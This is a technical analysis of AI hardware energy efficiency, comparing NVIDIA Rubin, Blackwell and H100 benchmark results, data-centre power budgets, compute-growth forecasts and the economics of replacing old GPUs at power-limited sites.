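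The test probably understated Rubin's gains for several reasons. The rack was an engineering sample with early software. DeepSeek R1 is smaller than the models Rubin suits best, and every request was a single prompt of 8,000 tokens with a 1,000-token answer. A long session with an AI agent would make more use of Rubin's memory bandwidth. On the other hand, CoreWeave sells access to Rubin, and SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's data. The power figures were also estimates of provisioned power, so an error in either rack's estimate would change every ratio in the table.

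### Rubin results since July

NVIDIA announced the 30-fold figure on 24 August 2026. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, describes it as NVIDIA's own measurement, pending review by SemiAnalysis. The test was AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX that replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses while an agent waits for its tools. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, argue that fixed-length prompts no longer resemble real traffic. Agents build up contexts of up to a million tokens, and over 95% of the input is text the model has already processed. A system that keeps this text in memory does not have to process it again, so AgentX results depend on caching as well as chip speed.

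The 30-fold gain applies to one speed, 160 tokens per second per user, which may well be near the GB300's limit for that model. A later AgentX result was much smaller. vLLM (2026) reported in October that Rubin had 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU at matched speed, or about 4.1 times per rated watt after dividing by the 1.92-fold rise in rated power. The same post gives up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in an MLPerf test of a model that handles images and text, or about 2.3 times per rated watt. NVIDIA staff helped write the post, so it isn't independent either.

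*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that InferenceX had added Rubin by November. The article compares Google's TPUs with Blackwell by cost, not power, but it shows how much these results depend on engineering effort. When a TPU beat the GB300 on one model, NVIDIA had engineers work nights and weekends to improve its score.

The largest published test with a set of common rules is MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, which plots throughput against speed per user for each system. NVIDIA (2026) gives these figures for Kimi K3, from November:

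| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's gain over GB300 is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. The power figures appear to be allocated rather than measured. Rubin's 100.89 kW is exactly 32/72 of the rack's 227 kW maximum, and the GB300 figure works out to 1.25 kW per GPU, below the 1.4 kW rating of the GPU alone. Using both systems' full power ratings would increase Rubin's lead per kilowatt.

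A more serious concern is that the GB300 run handled only one request per GPU, while Rubin handled 32. Decode is more efficient with large batches, so the GB300 run was very inefficient. The hardware was probably not the cause, since NVIDIA shows the GB300 serving the same model at up to about 215 tokens per second per user in AgentX. If the two tests are at all comparable, the GB300 was far below its limit at 56 tokens per second per user and could have served many more requests with better software or settings. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's is provisional.

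For planning, a 2- to 4-fold gain in performance per watt over a well-tuned Blackwell system is better supported than a 10- or 30-fold gain. The higher figures matter to companies that sell very fast responses or whose models run badly on Blackwell.

### Training gains less

Training processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight thousands of times, so extra memory bandwidth helps less than it does in decode. The GPUs also have to exchange updates to the weights, and one slow or broken GPU can hold up all the others. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into the model's arithmetic, is often around half.

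Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, tracked utilisation on H100 clusters. Better software alone raised utilisation from 34% in January 2024 to 54% by December when training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 128 GPUs in BF16. In FP8, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. Larger clusters can lose some of this gain. With a 70-billion-weight model in FP8, utilisation fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048, which means about 7% more energy per token.

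They put the site's energy use for GPT-3 at 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 1.05 trillion operations here:

BF16: 1.05 trillion ÷ 3.63 J ≈ 0.29 TFLOP per joule

FP8: 1.05 trillion ÷ 2.46 J ≈ 0.43 TFLOP per joule

The H100 is rated at 1.41 in BF16 and 2.83 in FP8, so the site got 20% of the rated efficiency in BF16 and 15% in FP8. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled the chip's rating but raised tokens per joule by only 48%, because communication and other steps around the arithmetic did not speed up with it.

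These energy figures combine measured speed with estimated power. They imply about 1.8 kW of site power per GPU at both precisions, so the power estimates probably come from equipment ratings, and actual energy use may be lower.

A GB200 has a higher power rating than an H100, so it must train more than 1.71 times as fast to save energy at the chip. Its peak rate is 2.53 times as high, so it can save energy even at somewhat lower utilisation. If an H100 reaches 54% utilisation in BF16, a GB200 breaks even at about 37%. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper links that join the 72 GPUs kept failing, and operators lacked good tools to find the faults. Patel and Nishball expected large efficiency gains by the end of that year as software matured. Until a cluster runs reliably, however, it also uses power while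 sitting idle between failures.

For Rubin there are results from MLPerf Training, which times how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) compares Rubin with the GB300 on equal numbers of GPUs. The last column divides each gain by the 1.64-fold rise in maximum rated power:

| Benchmark | GPUs | Speed over GB300 | Per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 1,024 | 1.94× | 1.18× |
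| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× | 0.97× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× | 0.97× |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× | 0.91× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5× | 0.91× |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× | 0.85× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4× | 0.85× |

NVIDIA rounds the first result to 2. Six of the seven benchmarks would show no gain per watt at Rubin's maximum power, but all seven would show gains of 1.09 to 1.51 times at the 1,800 W setting. The comparison includes no power measurements, so the true figures could be anywhere in or near these ranges.

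Either way, the gains are much closer to Rubin's 1.6-fold rise in peak BF16 throughput than to its 3.5-fold rise in FP8. Work that stays at 16 bits could explain this, as could time spent on memory access and communication. Communication between racks was not a big problem in the largest test. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 run from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of 97%. Better software will probably raise Rubin's scores, as it did the H100's, but a power-limited laboratory should not count on a threefold gain in training based on Rubin's FP8 rating.

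### Actual draw and throttling

A chip waiting for data draws less than its TDP, but dense matrix arithmetic can push it to its power limit. The chip then lowers its clock speed to stay within that limit, which is called power throttling. As a result, it may be unable to sustain its peak rating even when the software keeps every Tensor Core supplied with data.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared real power draw with ratings in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. They combined measurements from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public readings from a cloud company's MLPerf runs. Each server held eight H100s and was rated for a maximum of 10.2 kW. Even demanding training runs averaged no more than 76% of that, or about 970 W per GPU, counting the whole server's power. Estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27% to 37%, while a model based on the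 number of operations was wrong by about 11%.

If Patel and Nishball's estimates do rest on rated power, a draw of 76% of that rating would lower the BF16 figure from 3.63 joules per token to about 2.8. Peak arithmetic per rated watt overstates both the work real chips do and the power they use, so the two errors partly offset each other. At 54% utilisation and 76% of rated power, an H100 server would deliver about 71% of its rated performance per watt.

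Operators can also save energy by slowing GPUs that would otherwise finish early and wait. NVIDIA's newer training software does this by finding the steps that determine the overall pace and slowing the others. NVIDIA says the method targets savings of up to about 25% with little change in training time.

The size of the grid connection a site needs depends on its peak power draw as well as its average. Training runs thousands of GPUs in step, so the site's power draw rises when they compute and falls when they pause. The GB300's power supplies store energy to smooth the peaks, which NVIDIA says can reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

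Direct power measurements remain rare. MLCommons runs an optional test that records the whole system's power draw at the wall, but only two organisations submitted power results to MLPerf Inference v5.1, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Most tokens-per-megawatt figures are therefore still a measured speed divided by an assumed power.

### How 40,000 Rubin GPUs fit into 100 MW

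NVIDIA's 100 MW design allows 2.5 kW of grid power for each of its 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* describes the accompanying performance figures as estimates and predicts that real workloads will fall well short of them.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. NVIDIA expects a PUE of 1.1 for Rubin, which would leave 91 MW of the 100 for equipment. At the rack's maximum of 227 kW:

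91 MW ÷ 227 kW ≈ 400 racks, or about 28,800 GPUs

NVIDIA's 40,000 GPUs need 556 racks, each of which would have an average of 164 kW, or 72% of its maximum. That is 39% more racks than the same total power could run at maximum, close to the 40% that NVIDIA advertises for its MaxLPS power management.

Most data centres reserve each rack's maximum power in case every rack needs it at once, so power that one rack doesn't use isn't available to the others. In NVIDIA's example of a small 540 kW site, 170 kW goes unused, enough for another rack. MaxLPS measures the power used by every GPU and rack, compares it with the amount allocated, and reallocates the unused power to GPUs that can use it. NVIDIA describes a control loop that runs every few seconds and sends each GPU a new power limit through its server's management chip. If total demand approaches the site's limit, the system can lower the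 limits on individual GPUs.

This works best for inference, where racks reach peak power at different times. If each rack drew 101 kW, as in NVIDIA's inference test, 556 Rubin racks would draw 56 MW, well within the budget. The gain was larger for GB200 racks. Their provisioned power fell from 125 kW to 90 kW each, so the same budget fits 39% more of them.

MaxLPS helps less with training, because racks working in step all need power at the same time. NVIDIA acknowledges that a site that starts with mostly training may have to leave some rack positions empty and fill them as it moves towards inference. For such a site, the design's figure of 7.0 TFLOP/s per watt in dense FP8 is too high. If every rack could draw its maximum power at once, the site would hold 28,800 GPUs with a combined peak of about 505 EFLOP/s, or 5.0 TFLOP/s per watt. At the 39.5% FP8 utilisation of the H100 runs, the site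 would do about 2.0 TFLOP/s of useful work per watt.

The power-control software for MaxLPS is also still a preview, and NVIDIA says customers should not use it in production outside authorised projects. NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot* tells operators to treat the 40% figure only as a starting point for an experiment.

### How much cooling is left to save?

In NVIDIA's power budget for a typical 100 MW site, cooling and other facility overhead use 20 MW, and losses in the racks use 10 MW. Another 10 MW goes unused because of failures, restarts and time spent saving progress, leaving 60 MW for AI work. The 20 MW of facility overhead corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, the figure NVIDIA gives for Blackwell systems.

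Rubin's lower PUE of 1.1 comes from cooling the whole rack with liquid at an inlet temperature of 45 °C. Outside air can cool water that warm for much of the year in many climates, so the site rarely needs its chillers, the refrigeration machines that use most of the cooling power. Lowering the PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 raises the power available for equipment from 80 MW to 91 MW, or 14%. Not every site will achieve this gain. Ibarra and colleagues used the same PUE for Rubin and Blackwell because most data centres have to cool several kinds of equipment.

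PUE also misses part of the benefit because fans inside a server count as computing equipment, as Newkirk and colleagues point out. An eight-GPU H100 server has 12 fan modules. Removing them saves electricity but can make PUE slightly worse, because the equipment uses less power while the building's overhead stays the same.

At a site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1, eliminating all the energy used for cooling and power distribution would free only 10% more power for computing. Reducing losses from failures and restarts could bring a similar gain.

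## How much would slower gains change forecasts of AI compute?

If performance per watt grows 15% a year instead of 40%, a company with a fixed power supply will have less than half as much AI compute after four years and about a seventh as much after ten. As long as power supplies double every year, the four-year shortfall delays compute growth by about one year. Once power stops growing, the delay is several years. If memory chips or money run out before electricity, performance per watt affects the forecast much less.

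### The compute identity

Four factors multiply to give the computing a site can use:

usable compute = site power × share reaching the chips × peak operations per joule × utilisation

The AI company xAI had the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, called Colossus. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. At 700 W each, the chips account for 140 MW, or 47% of the total. With the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, the site delivers:

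300 MW × 0.47 × 1.41 TFLOP per joule × 0.40 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Neither the share nor the utilisation can exceed 100%, so Colossus could gain at most a factor of about 2 from the share and 2.5 from utilisation. Only site power and operations per joule can keep growing for a decade.

Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. The supercomputer data covers peak performance, so utilisation doesn't apply, and it measures efficiency for the whole site, so the share is already included. Performance growth should therefore equal power growth times efficiency growth. Pilz and colleagues found that power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and efficiency by 1.34, which multiply to 2.68, but that performance grew by only 2.5.

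Each system's performance is its power times its efficiency, so if trends are fitted on a logarithmic scale to the same systems, the growth factors for power and efficiency multiply to exactly the growth factor for performance. The published rates can differ from this if one fit leaves out systems with missing data or if the figures are rounded. Rounding explains most of the gap here. The same paper also gives the power trend as a doubling every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.90 a year, and 1.90 × 1.34 ≈ 2.54. The 90% interval for power growth, 1.6 to 2.2, is also much wider than the gap.

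On these figures, power contributed a little over two-thirds of the growth in performance, and efficiency contributed the rest. OpenAI has depended even more on power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its compute grew about fourfold each year. This implies that efficiency grew by about 33% a year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33). If efficiency had grown by 15% a year instead, OpenAI's compute would still have grown 3.45-fold each year.

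### Four and ten years at fixed power

The table shows how much compute a fixed power supply supports at different rates of efficiency growth, relative to today. It assumes that the share and utilisation stay constant and that the owner replaces every chip by the end of the period.

| Efficiency growth a year | Where a similar rate appears | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | TSMC's same-speed power savings, N7 to A14 | 1.7× | 4.0× |
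| 25% | Company-owned supercomputers (27%) | 2.4× | 9.3× |
| 34% | All leading supercomputers | 3.2× | 19× |
| 40% | Epoch AI's rate for leading chips | 3.8× | 29× |

With the same power, the highest rate would support 2.2 times as much compute as the lowest after four years and 7.2 times as much after ten. A company that doubled its power every year would need about 14 months of growth to make up the first gap and 34 months to make up the second. NVIDIA's 16-bit ratings since the H100 imply even slower gains than the top row, at 5% a year. At that rate, compute would grow to 1.2 times its starting level after four years and 1.6 times after ten if power stayed constant.

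A slowdown also delays the date at which a company reaches a given amount of compute. Let p be the yearly growth factor of power, a the faster growth factor of efficiency and b the slower one. To match what the faster case reaches after T years, the slower case needs an extra

t = T × ln(a ÷ b) ÷ ln(p × b)

With T = 4, a = 1.40 and b = 1.15, the delay depends heavily on power:

| Growth in power a year | Extra time needed |
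|---|---|
| None | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 11 months |

The last figure is shorter than 14 months because the slower efficiency gains continue while power catches up.

Ten-year forecasts are more sensitive to efficiency growth because power is unlikely to double every year for ten years, which would multiply it by 1,024. If power doubled every year for four years and then grew 10% a year for six, it would rise 28-fold. Compute would then rise 115-fold if efficiency grew 15% a year and 820-fold if it grew 40% a year. In the 40% case, efficiency would contribute slightly more than power to the increase.

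### Old chips delay the effect

The identity depends on the average efficiency of all the chips a company runs, and the newest chip is usually much more efficient than that average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit throughput. They would draw over 10 GW, excluding servers and buildings. That is about 670 W per H100-equivalent, only slightly less than the 700 W drawn by the H100, a 2022 chip.

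New sites do not always raise average efficiency either. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest known AI data centre, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW. That is roughly 1,570 W of site power per H100-equivalent, which is no more efficient than Colossus at 1,500 W.

Replacing old chips also reduces the effect of a slowdown on total compute at first. For example, a company with fixed power might move a fifth of it to new chips each year. If chip efficiency had long grown 34% a year and then slowed to 15%, the company's compute would still rise 2.2-fold over the next four years, because it would be replacing chips from the period of faster growth. The efficiency of the newest chip would rise only 1.7-fold in that time. Without the slowdown, the company's compute would have risen 3.2-fold. A forecaster who looks only at total compute could therefore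 miss a slowdown in chip efficiency for several years.

### Power for the largest training runs

In 2025, forecasters expected the largest AI systems to need several gigawatts by 2030. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and projected a system with two million chips, 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits and a power demand of 9 GW. Based on these rounded figures, the whole site would deliver 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 0.67 for Colossus.

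Rubin is not on course for that at 16 bits. A 100 MW site that can power every rack at its maximum draw holds about 28,800 Rubin GPUs, which gives 1.15 TFLOP/s per watt in BF16. At that efficiency, reaching 2 × 10²² FLOP/s would take about 17 GW instead of the forecast 9 GW. In FP8, it would take only about 4 GW. The forecast could therefore be too low by a factor of nearly two or too high by a factor of more than two, depending on whether laboratories still train in 16 bits in 2030.

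The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the power industry, studied the same question with Epoch AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW at peak in 2030, according to Epoch AI's summary. Latitude Media reports that the largest models needed 100 to 150 MW each at the time, and that power demand had historically grown 2.2 times a year.

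That baseline already contains an assumption about efficiency. A training run's total compute is power times efficiency times duration, if utilisation stays constant. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 4.2 times a year for the compute of the largest runs and 1.4 times for their duration:

4.2 ÷ (2.2 × 1.4) ≈ 1.36

A forecaster who extends the trend of 2.2-fold annual growth in power implicitly assumes that efficiency will keep growing by about 36% a year. That trend would take power from 125 MW in 2025 to 6.4 GW in 2030. If efficiency grew only 15% a year while compute and duration kept to their trends, power would grow 2.6-fold a year and reach 15 GW in 2030, near the top of the forecast range.

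The length of training runs affects the forecast even more than efficiency does. If three-month runs lengthened by 40% a year, they would last 16 months after five years, and their methods would be badly out of date by the time they finished. If runs stopped getting longer and efficiency grew 34% a year, the same growth in compute would require about 38 GW in 2030. That is far beyond the forecast range, so developers would more likely settle for less compute.

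Power has so far grown faster than these forecasts assumed. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. That analysis covers only the power for computing equipment and runs through 2028, so it includes some unfinished sites. But New Carlisle's 1.1 GW supports the faster rate, since growth of 1.9 times a year from Colossus would not have reached 1.1 GW until early 2027. By June 2030, growth from Colossus would reach about 24 GW at 2.3 times a year, compared with 9 GW at 1.9 times, so a forecast can be as wrong about the supply of power as about efficiency.

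### Electricity forecasts for the whole sector

Most national electricity forecasts start from an amount of computing and estimate how much electricity it needs, so more efficient chips lower the forecast. At a power-limited site, more efficient chips instead increase the amount of computing and leave electricity use unchanged.

Energy Central's *AI, Data Centers And Load Growth* describes the scenarios that EPRI published in 2024 for all US data centres:

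| Scenario | Growth in electricity use a year | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low: limited AI adoption, large efficiency gains | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | 6.8% |
| Highest: rapid AI adoption, limited efficiency gains | 15% | 9.1% |

The highest share is twice the lowest, but the scenarios vary adoption and efficiency together, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difference comes from chips.

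A year later, EPRI and Epoch AI expected AI alone to need about as much power as the upper scenarios had projected for all US data centres. S&P Global reported that they put US AI demand at 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. If AI drew 70% of 50 GW on average, it would use about 307 TWh a year, or 7% to 8% of the roughly 4,000 TWh the US consumes.

Suppose the 50 GW forecast is based on efficiency growing 34% a year. If efficiency instead grew 15% a year for five years, the same computing would need 50 × (1.34 ÷ 1.15)⁵ ≈ 107 GW. Utilities could hardly supply that by 2030, so power demand would more likely stay closer to 50 GW, and the country would get about half the forecast compute.

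Global forecasts are higher still. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research from RAND, a US policy institute, that AI data centres may need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The report also forecast about 21 GW for 2025, which has proved fairly accurate. The chips in Epoch AI's sales data would draw over 10 GW, and servers, networks and cooling multiply chip power by roughly 1.5 to 2.2, so the total would be at least 15 to 22 GW. In July 2026, Epoch AI put the global power draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

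The 2030 figure can't be tested yet, because it requires 69% growth every year after 2027. RAND's forecast is based on chip supply, so watts per chip matter more to it than operations per watt. If NVIDIA doubles both a GPU's power draw and its throughput, operations per watt stay the same, but the same number of GPUs needs twice as much generating capacity.

### When something else runs out first

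A company can buy new compute only until it reaches the tightest of several limits:

new compute = the smallest of
power × operations per joule,
money × operations per dollar,
wafers × operations per wafer,
memory × operations per unit of memory

Performance per watt appears only in the first, and the other ratios can move quite differently. Rubin and Blackwell each have two compute dies near the maximum printable size, so throughput per GPU is a rough guide to operations per wafer. These are the gains from the GB200 to Rubin:

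| Precision | Per watt, at maximum power | Per wafer, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.83× | 3.5× |
| 16-bit | 0.83× | 1.6× |

One chip gave a company short of wafers 60% more 16-bit compute but gave a power-limited company 17% less. By contrast, a new TSMC node relieves a shortage of power more than a shortage of wafers. At N3E's clock speed, N2 does 1.43 times as much work per joule as N3E but fits only about 1.15 times as many transistors on a wafer.

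In 2026, memory was the tightest limit on worldwide chip production. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to estimate how many GPUs manufacturers can make, because HBM is scarce. While that shortage lasts, adding power capacity does not increase the number of GPUs produced. A single site can still be short of power, because its owner may be able to outbid others for chips but cannot buy a grid connection that hasn't been built.

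Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on a GB300 in late 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. Its measure of performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so switching to a format half as long counts as a gain only if throughput more than doubles. By the same measure, performance per watt of rated power rose by a factor of 1.9.

Electricity is also a small part of what a data centre costs. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year spread over five years. Running at its full 1.1 GW, it would use 9.6 TWh a year, which would cost about $675 million at an assumed $70 per MWh. Electricity would therefore be 9% of the combined yearly cost, and using 30% less of it would lower the cost of computing by about 3%, with some further saving from smaller substations and cooling plant. Performance per watt matters to AI companies far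 more because they can't get enough power than because of the electricity bill.

If spending stopped growing, AI compute growth would slow more than it would under most efficiency slowdowns. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is growth of about 59% a year. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity grows about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI finds annual growth of about 2.5-fold since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The match is partly coincidental, since the cloud companies also spend on buildings and non-AI computing. With flat spending, annual growth in new capacity would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold, even if chips improved as fast as before.

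So far there is little sign of that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin generation.

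A company limited by money, unlike one limited by power, can get more compute if the same chip becomes cheaper. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, largely because Google pays only its suppliers' production costs and margins, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's margin. Competition could pass some of that saving on to other buyers, but it would be a one-time gain.

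Chip sales fund much of the research behind new nodes and designs. If spending on AI chips levelled off, NVIDIA and TSMC would have less reason to keep raising their research budgets, and performance per watt might improve more slowly too. Sales of phone and PC chips would still fund some of that research. Forecasters who lower their estimate of spending but leave efficiency growth at 40% are probably too optimistic for the 2030s.

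### Hardware and algorithms

Better algorithms have made AI cheaper much faster than better chips have. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

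The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of running a model is described as six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. On a logarithmic scale, a sixth of that rate is about 1.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for performance per dollar. Hardware therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and smaller models, better training, better serving software and lower profit margins account for the remaining factor of about 8.5. Even if the cost of running a model were entirely proportional to its energy use, cutting yearly efficiency growth from 40% to 15% would reduce the yearly price fall only from 13-fold to about 10.7-fold.

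The 13-fold rate is an average over models of different ages. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up, so part of the early fall comes from lower markups rather than less computation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to the same mixture of hardware, algorithms and competition.

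For training, researchers measure how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI puts the reduction at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The highest figures are for catching up, which means matching a level another model has already reached, with less compute than any model before. That is easier than reaching a new level, because the follower can copy known methods and train on the leader's outputs.

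| Yearly fall in training compute for the same capability | Time to offset a 2.2-fold hardware gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months |

By this comparison, less than a year of algorithmic progress would make up for four years of efficiency growth at the slowest rate instead of the fastest.

Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms may have contributed even more than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced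 the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

At 8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s, Colossus would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A run of that size does not need a multi-gigawatt site. It is also smaller than the 2025 forecasts implied, because they assumed that the compute of leading training runs would keep growing at least fourfold a year. The largest run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If outsiders overestimated the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish says they often do, they also underestimated how much better algorithms contributed to those models.

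Smaller training runs don't remove the need for power, because most of a laboratory's compute is used for other work. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs required. Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments and serving users. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

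Demand from users is also growing quickly. Epoch AI warned in 2026 that a shortage was probably near, particularly for AI agents working with long texts. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated compute now serves about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If power had been the limit and efficiency had grown by 15% instead of 34%, capacity would have grown about 3.9-fold.

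Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. That would limit how much better algorithms could make up for slow hardware. In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete reliably. Because time horizon and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019, they derive that growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. In one of their projections, slower growth in compute delays a milestone by seven years.

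If they are right, a slowdown delays capabilities by as long as it delays compute, which by the calculation above is 11 months if power keeps doubling and 5.6 years if it stops growing. Their model rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own software without needing more compute. A laboratory whose AI researchers learn more from each experiment could therefore lose less time than the model predicts, but it would still have to run those experiments on the chips it has the power to run.

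## What should data-centre builders do differently?

If efficiency gains slow, builders should keep their chips longer and contract for more power. An owner who can't get more power should still replace chips sooner than one who can, because old chips use electricity that newer ones would turn into more computing. New chips arrive every year, but a grid connection can take more than five years, so a wrong guess about power is harder to correct than one about chips. Whether or not gains slow, new buildings need to handle racks that draw several hundred kilowatts.

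### Replacing 76,000 H100s

A company with a 100 MW site full of H100s would have about 76,000 of them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need power equipment for about 131 MW. The same site could run 28,800 Rubin GPUs at maximum power.

The company has already paid about $40,000 for each H100, including its share of the servers and network. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour for electricity and space. For Rubin, Ibarra and colleagues estimate a full cost to the owner of $3.57 per GPU-hour, covering the chip, electricity and building. Both hourly costs apply year-round.

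We value computing at $2.35 per H100-hour, the price of one-year contracts in March 2026, and assume the company sells 70% of its hours. By peak ratings, one Rubin GPU is equivalent to 8.8 H100s at 8-bit precision and 4.0 at 16-bit precision.

| Per year | Keep the H100s | Refit, 8-bit work | Refit, 16-bit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, in H100s | 76,000 | 255,000 | 116,000 |
| Income | $1.10 billion | $3.67 billion | $1.68 billion |
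| Cost | $0.27 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Left over | $0.83 billion | $2.77 billion | $0.78 billion |

If a second 100 MW is available, the company should keep the H100s and put Rubin in the new site. It should switch off the H100s only if an hour of H100 time sells for less than about $0.57, because they would then no longer cover their running costs. Without more power, the company should replace the H100s now if it does 8-bit work, because keeping them means giving up the $2.77 billion that Rubin could earn. For 16-bit work, keeping them is slightly better.

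A high price for computing therefore keeps old chips running where power is plentiful, but favours the refit where power is fixed, because the refit gives the company more computing to sell. The 16-bit refit would pay at $2.56 per H100-hour.

Electricity prices hardly affect the choice. At $70 per MWh, a full 100 MW costs $61 million a year with either set of chips.

The 8-bit column assumes that customers pay for Rubin in proportion to its rating. Recent rents roughly support this. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that on 7 September the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and the B200 for $6.75, which is 2.1 times as much for a chip with 2.3 times the 8-bit rating. The table also leaves out the building work. A hall built for air-cooled H100s needs new plumbing before it can take Rubin, and each month of closure would cost about $70 million in lost profit.

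### When does a refit start to pay?

On the same figures, a refit costs $634 million a year more than keeping the old chips, which bring in $1,095 million. To cover that, the refitted site needs 1 + 634 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 1.58 times as much computing from the same power. If site efficiency grows at a yearly rate g, new chips reach that level after

ln 1.58 ÷ ln(1 + g) years

In the last column of this table, the value of computing also falls by 10% a year. In both columns, the cost of filling the site with new chips stays constant.

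| Efficiency growth a year | Constant value of computing | Value falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 25% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 34% | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 40% | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |

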